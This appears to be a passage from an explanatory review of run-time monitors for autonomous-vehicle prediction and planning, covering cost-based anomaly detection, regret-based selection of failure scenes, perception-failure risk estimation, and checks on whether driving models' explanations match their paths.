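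The two data-free versions of the monitor flagged 5.4% and 6.4% of the horizons (about 210 and 250). The degradation tests flagged 5.4% and 5.8%, reachability flagged 8.8%, and time to collision with a one-second threshold flagged 17.4%. The likelihood monitor flagged 58.5%, so an engineer would have to review more than half of the recordings.

Flagging few scenes is useful only if they are the right ones. The researchers had no labels to check this against, so they looked through the detections. In one scene, the predictor expected a pedestrian near a crosswalk to stand still, but the pedestrian moved quickly towards the ego vehicle. Their monitor flagged this scene and the reachability method did not. The reachability and likelihood methods more often flagged scenes in which the forecasts were accurate and nothing was unsafe. The degradation tests seemed to be about as good as the monitor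 at picking out the right scenes. The inspection therefore again favours methods that monitor cost over methods that monitor surprise, but it does not show that one cost-based method is better than another.

The third use was deciding when to re-plan. Planners normally recalculate the path at fixed intervals, even when everything is going as expected. Re-planning only when the monitor raises an alarm could save energy and free computing power for other components. Farid and colleagues tried this only as a proof of concept and left a full study to future work. Missed alarms would be more serious under this scheme, because the vehicle would keep following an outdated plan that a fixed schedule would soon have replaced.

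These experiments did not test whether braking or changing course after an alarm reduces collisions. The main test scored whole prediction horizons, so an alarm could count as a success even if it came too late for the vehicle to respond. Any reduction in collisions would also depend on how the vehicle responds and on how much harm false alarms cause, for instance when a car behind has to brake suddenly.

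## Does the approach hold up in unfamiliar conditions, and what has followed it?

The monitor depends on fairly realistic forecasts. Nakamura and colleagues, who are outside Pavone's group, tested it in conditions where it lacked such forecasts. They had a planner drive through 96 simulated 20-second scenes using predictions from AgentFormer, a neural predictor trained on nuScenes. The other simulated vehicles reacted to the ego vehicle. The monitor flagged all 96 scenes as failures.

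Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from the people in nuScenes that the predicted costs were far from the real ones, making almost any outcome look like an anomaly. Their retraining results give this some support. AgentFormer's average displacement error (ADE) was 0.37 on nuScenes and between 0.61 and 0.64 in the simulator. After the researchers retrained it on 20 simulated scenes in which mispredictions had done little harm, the error in the simulator fell to 0.39. Most of the extra error seems to have come from unfamiliar driving. The researchers did not rerun the monitor with the retrained predictor, which would have tested their explanation directly.

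An alarm in every scene can't be used to tell which scenes went badly, and most of these went fairly well. In 17 of the 20 held-out test scenes, the collision cost averaged 0.4, against 10.8 in the other three. The alarms could still be defended as a warning about the predictor as a whole, because it did become much less accurate in the simulator. Nakamura and colleagues write that its errors doubled, although by their own figures average displacement error rose by 64–72% and final displacement error by 24–56%. A constant alarm in an unfamiliar city may well mean that the predictor is unfit for use there.

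The comparison also put the monitor at a disadvantage. The other methods ranked the scenes and kept the worst 20, so they could not have flagged every scene. The monitor gave only a yes or no for each scene, and the paper does not specify how many alarms counted as a yes. If one was enough, the many checks in a 20-second scene would make an alarm likely even with a well-calibrated predictor. Ranking the scenes by how extreme their costs were might have helped, but not if most of the observed costs were higher than every sampled one, because those scenes would all tie for first.

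### Judging the decision in hindsight

Nakamura and colleagues propose to find harmful mispredictions by their regret, which is how much worse the vehicle's action was than the best action available in hindsight. Their planner maximises a reward, which works like a planning cost with the sign reversed. After the drive, they recalculate the reward of every path the planner could have chosen, using the real movements of the other road users in place of the forecasts:

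$$\text{Regret} = \max_a R(a) - R(\hat{a})$$

*R*(*a*) is the recalculated reward of path *a*, and *â* is the path the vehicle took. If a misprediction didn't affect the choice of path, the regret is near zero, even if the displacement error is large. The calculation doesn't use the predicted costs, so a badly calibrated predictor can't distort the regret the way it distorts the monitor's threshold.

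If the predictor correctly rates a cut-in as unlikely and it happens anyway, the regret may be high even though the forecast was right. The monitor avoids this problem. The method also assumes that the planner always makes the best choice for its forecasts, so any mistakes the planner makes count as prediction failures.

Rewards are hard to compare between scenes, which led the researchers to a second version. In one of their scenes, the predictor expects a stopped truck to accelerate, and the ego vehicle starts to change lanes and collides. In the other, the vehicle swerves aggressively around traffic at an intersection. The regrets are 11.4 and 11.7, so the collision scores slightly better than the swerve. The second version replaces each reward with a probability:

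$$P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(a')}}$$

The scores become 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve, which is the order most people would choose.

The new order, however, hardly depends on how bad the vehicle's own choice was. If the formula is applied as written, a reward gap of 11.4 makes the vehicle's actual path about 90,000 times less probable than the best one. The actual path's probability is practically zero in both scenes, so the score is effectively the probability of the best path. The truck scene scores higher because one path clearly stood out there, while the intersection had several paths that were nearly as good. In practice, the two versions agreed on 19 of the 20 scenes they selected. The probability version replaced a scene in which the vehicle is slightly too cautious with one in which it drives through stopped traffic, which does look worse.

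Average displacement error (ADE) selected very different scenes from regret. Only 35% of the 20 scenes with the highest ADE were also among those with the highest regret, compared with about 21% expected by chance. In one scene that only ADE selected, most of the error came from repeated predictions that a faraway vehicle would change lanes.

The researchers then checked whether high-regret scenes are useful for training. They retrained AgentFormer on different selections from the 76 scenes not reserved for testing and had the vehicle drive again. These are the results in the three high-regret test scenes, averaged over three training runs:

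| Retraining data | Collision cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 lowest-regret scenes | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 20 random scenes | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 highest-regret scenes | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 scenes | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Using the high-regret scenes reduced the collision cost far more than using the same number of random ones, though using all the data worked better still. The high-regret scenes reduced regret no more than random scenes did, which is odd because they were chosen by regret. There were only three test scenes, so one unusual encounter could explain much of either result.

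Regret can't replace the monitor during a drive, because scoring a decision requires knowing what everyone else did over the following seconds. Nakamura and colleagues used it only on stored drives, and they leave run-time monitors based on high-regret data to future work. The 2022 monitor checks each moment as it arrives, so the vehicle could still brake. Regret looks like the better tool for choosing training data after a drive, when everyone's later actions are already known.

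### From prediction errors to perception errors

Both methods can fail if the sensors miss a car, because the car is then left out of the observed cost and the log used to calculate regret. Pavone and other co-authors addressed such errors in two later papers, again asking whether the error matters to the plan.

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a separate program to detect perception faults. Suppose the radar detects a car ahead but the camera doesn't, and the vehicle wrongly trusts the camera. After the program identifies the fault, a second component constructs plausible versions of the scene that include the car. The paper contributes the last step, which estimates how much riskier the current plan is in the plausible scenes than in the perceived one.

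For this step, a trajectory predictor samples 1,000 futures for each version of the scene, and a cost function scores them. The estimator then calculates

$$\text{Relative risk} = P(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

where *A* is the cost in the perceived scene and *B* the cost in the plausible ones. The threshold *θ* is a high percentile of *A*, so it adapts to the scene. If a correctly perceived car is already making the situation dangerous, a small error about a distant cyclist adds little relative risk and causes no alarm. *A* and *B* are related, because most of the scene is the same in both, but the estimator samples them separately and has no data on the relationship. Antonante and colleagues therefore use copulas, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one, to find the lowest relative risk that any relationship would allow. The estimator raises an alarm if that lowest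 value is above 0.9.

They tested the estimator in 100 simulated nuPlan scenarios with deliberate faults, such as missed cars, nonexistent obstacles and wrong speeds. The vehicle collided in 24 scenarios. With *θ* at the 99th percentile, the estimator caught 22 of those collisions and raised five false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.86. A monitor based on collision probability scored 0.43 at best. A reachability monitor caught 23 of the collisions but scored only 0.39. Its scores imply alarms in 94 of the 100 scenarios, so it had much the same problem as the 2022 monitor in the simulator.

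The estimator's first alarm came 4.7 seconds before the collision on average, with a median of 3.0 seconds. It can warn early because it compares two forecasts instead of waiting for events to depart from one. But this comparison gives no protection against a misprediction that affects both versions of the scene.

The test may overstate how well the estimator would perform on the road, because the plausible scenes were the true scenes with slight noise, about 0.2 metres in position. In effect, the vehicle already had a nearly correct picture of what it had missed. The collision-probability monitor used the same scenes, so this doesn't explain the estimator's lead over it, but the absolute scores may well be lower with a real scene generator.

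The statistical guarantee also appears not to cover the best setting, the 99th percentile. With 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, the method must allow for an error of about 3.9 percentage points in each estimated share. An upper limit for the 99th percentile would then have to lie above 102.9% of the samples, which is impossible. Read literally, the formula could never raise an alarm at that setting, so the program presumably used a substitute, such as the highest sampled cost. A valid limit would require about 15,000 samples. At the 95th percentile, 1,000 samples are enough, and the F1 score was 0.79.

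More samples would slow the estimator, which at 0.29 seconds per estimate was already too slow for continuous use. Forecasting took about three-quarters of that time. In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) replaced most of the pipeline with one neural network, SPARQ. It takes the perceived scene, a candidate plan and the fault detector's estimate of the missed road user's position and speed, and classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical. If the plan is unsafe, SPARQ searches the alternatives it has scored for a better one. It can evaluate about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds.

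To train SPARQ, the researchers took recorded scenes from Las Vegas and hid a road user from the planner. They then put that road user back and scored the plan the planner had made, using a ranked list of rules with collision avoidance at the top. Repeating this gave about 1.5 million examples. On new scenes, SPARQ caught 92% of the safety-critical plans, and 72% of its safety-critical warnings were right. A reachability method also caught 92%, but only 35% of its warnings were right.

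SPARQ learned what counts as dangerous from a scoring system that used simple forecasts, in which vehicles keep to their lanes and pedestrians walk at constant velocity. A plan that is safe only if the next car stays in its lane would probably have earned a good score in training, which is the same mistake as in Farid and colleagues' example of the two turning cars. SPARQ may therefore judge the effect of a missed car well but the effect of a wrong forecast poorly.

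The tests described so far did not show whether acting on an alarm makes driving safer. The conference version of the SPARQ paper, *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), tested this in two simulators, where SPARQ could trigger a fallback manoeuvre. It reports five times better safety with a 10% loss in the planner's performance. When the researchers trained SPARQ entirely in simulation and applied it to real recordings from Las Vegas, safety improved by only 10%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the difference suggests that SPARQ, too, becomes much less useful in unfamiliar conditions. In the 2024 version, Chakraborty and colleagues had listed new places and different driving habits as problems for future work.

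### When one network does the driving

Many newer driving systems provide neither the sampled futures nor the planning cost that the 2022 monitor needs. In an end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data into a path for the ego vehicle. Some of these networks, called vision-language-action models, also write a short explanation of their next action. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that public evidence that end-to-end systems are safe consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees. It predicts that practical vehicles will still need something to constrain or monitor the network as it drives.

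The most direct solution is to restore the missing parts. Some existing monitors run a separate trajectory predictor beside the driving network, compare the network's path with the predicted traffic, and hand control to a simpler system if the two conflict. SPARQ could work similarly, because it evaluates a finished plan and doesn't need the planner's cost. Engineers could also give the 2022 monitor a separate predictor and cost function, but an alarm would then indicate an error in the added predictor that the driving network might not have made.

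The probability version of regret needs no reward function if the planner supplies the probabilities. Nakamura and colleagues showed this on a small wheeled robot whose network generated paths for the robot and a pedestrian together. Regret was 0.08 when the robot predicted the pedestrian correctly, 0.05 when a wrong prediction made no difference, and 0.31 when a wrong prediction led to a collision. Each figure comes from a single encounter. The calculation used the network's paths for the pedestrian, so a network that generates only the robot's path would need a different calculation.

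Other researchers look for signs of trouble inside the network. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a small monitor on a driving network's internal representations of other road users, the ego vehicle and the map. The paper reports that this monitor warned earlier than other run-time monitors and better distinguished dangerous moments from safe ones. Unlike the 2022 monitor, it has to learn from examples of failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) avoids that requirement for robots that handle objects by combining a fast check for inconsistent actions with a check on whether the task is progressing.

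Access to a network's internals may help a monitor less than one would expect. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor on the internal planning representation of VAD, an end-to-end driving network, and obtained an AUROC of 0.868. A monitor that used only the vehicle's own motion, its driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. This comparison defined failure as a high ADE between the planned and recorded paths, the kind of measure that Pavone and his co-authors distrust, but Advani reports the same pattern for a broad range of other planning failures.

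Another possible check is whether a model's written explanation matches its planned path. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open vision-language-action model from NVIDIA. They judged a third of the explanations unreliable, usually because the text described something that wasn't there. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 didn't match their paths. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a sign of danger, and checking for one requires neither a planning cost nor a forecast.

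The method is still far from a finished monitor. The automated version, which uses a language model to compare the text with the path, had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the model, and false alarms were common. People had first removed the unreliable explanations by hand, which no one can do in a moving car. Only 16 of the 42 explanations for lane changes were reliable, and a wrong guess about a neighbouring car matters a great deal during a lane change.

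Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied unfamiliar conditions more directly in *Lost in Fog*, adding noise, fog and extreme lighting to the camera images of an earlier Alpamayo model in 1,996 scenarios. When the disturbance changed the model's explanation, its path shifted 5.3 times as much as when the explanation stayed the same. This suggests that the explanations carry information about how far to trust the path. But a car in fog has no clear image of the same scene for comparison, so a run-time monitor would need some other way to detect that the explanation had changed.

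Pavone's group has recently studied the explanations themselves. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, with Pavone as one of two senior authors, distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the network chose its path (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, 2026). They compared two versions of Alpamayo, one of them trained further by reinforcement learning, on 200 scenes. The extra training often improved the path while the explanation stayed the same or got worse.

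They argue that engineers should train for faithfulness rather than only measure it afterwards. Their critic, Pinocchio, checks each link in the chain from camera image to scene description, justification, chosen manoeuvre and finally path. Its scores serve as a reward in training. Faithfulness improved by 4% over the best existing method and by 18% over training on path error alone. On artificially altered scenes with rare hazards, the network responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model.

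This is a training method and doesn't raise alarms during a drive. Foutter and colleagues also point out that a network can write a consistent explanation while choosing its path in some other way, so a clean result from Pinocchio, or from a check like Yu and colleagues', can't verify the decision itself. The work also departs somewhat from the planning cost, since its training objective measures a path's quality by its ADE from the human driver's path.
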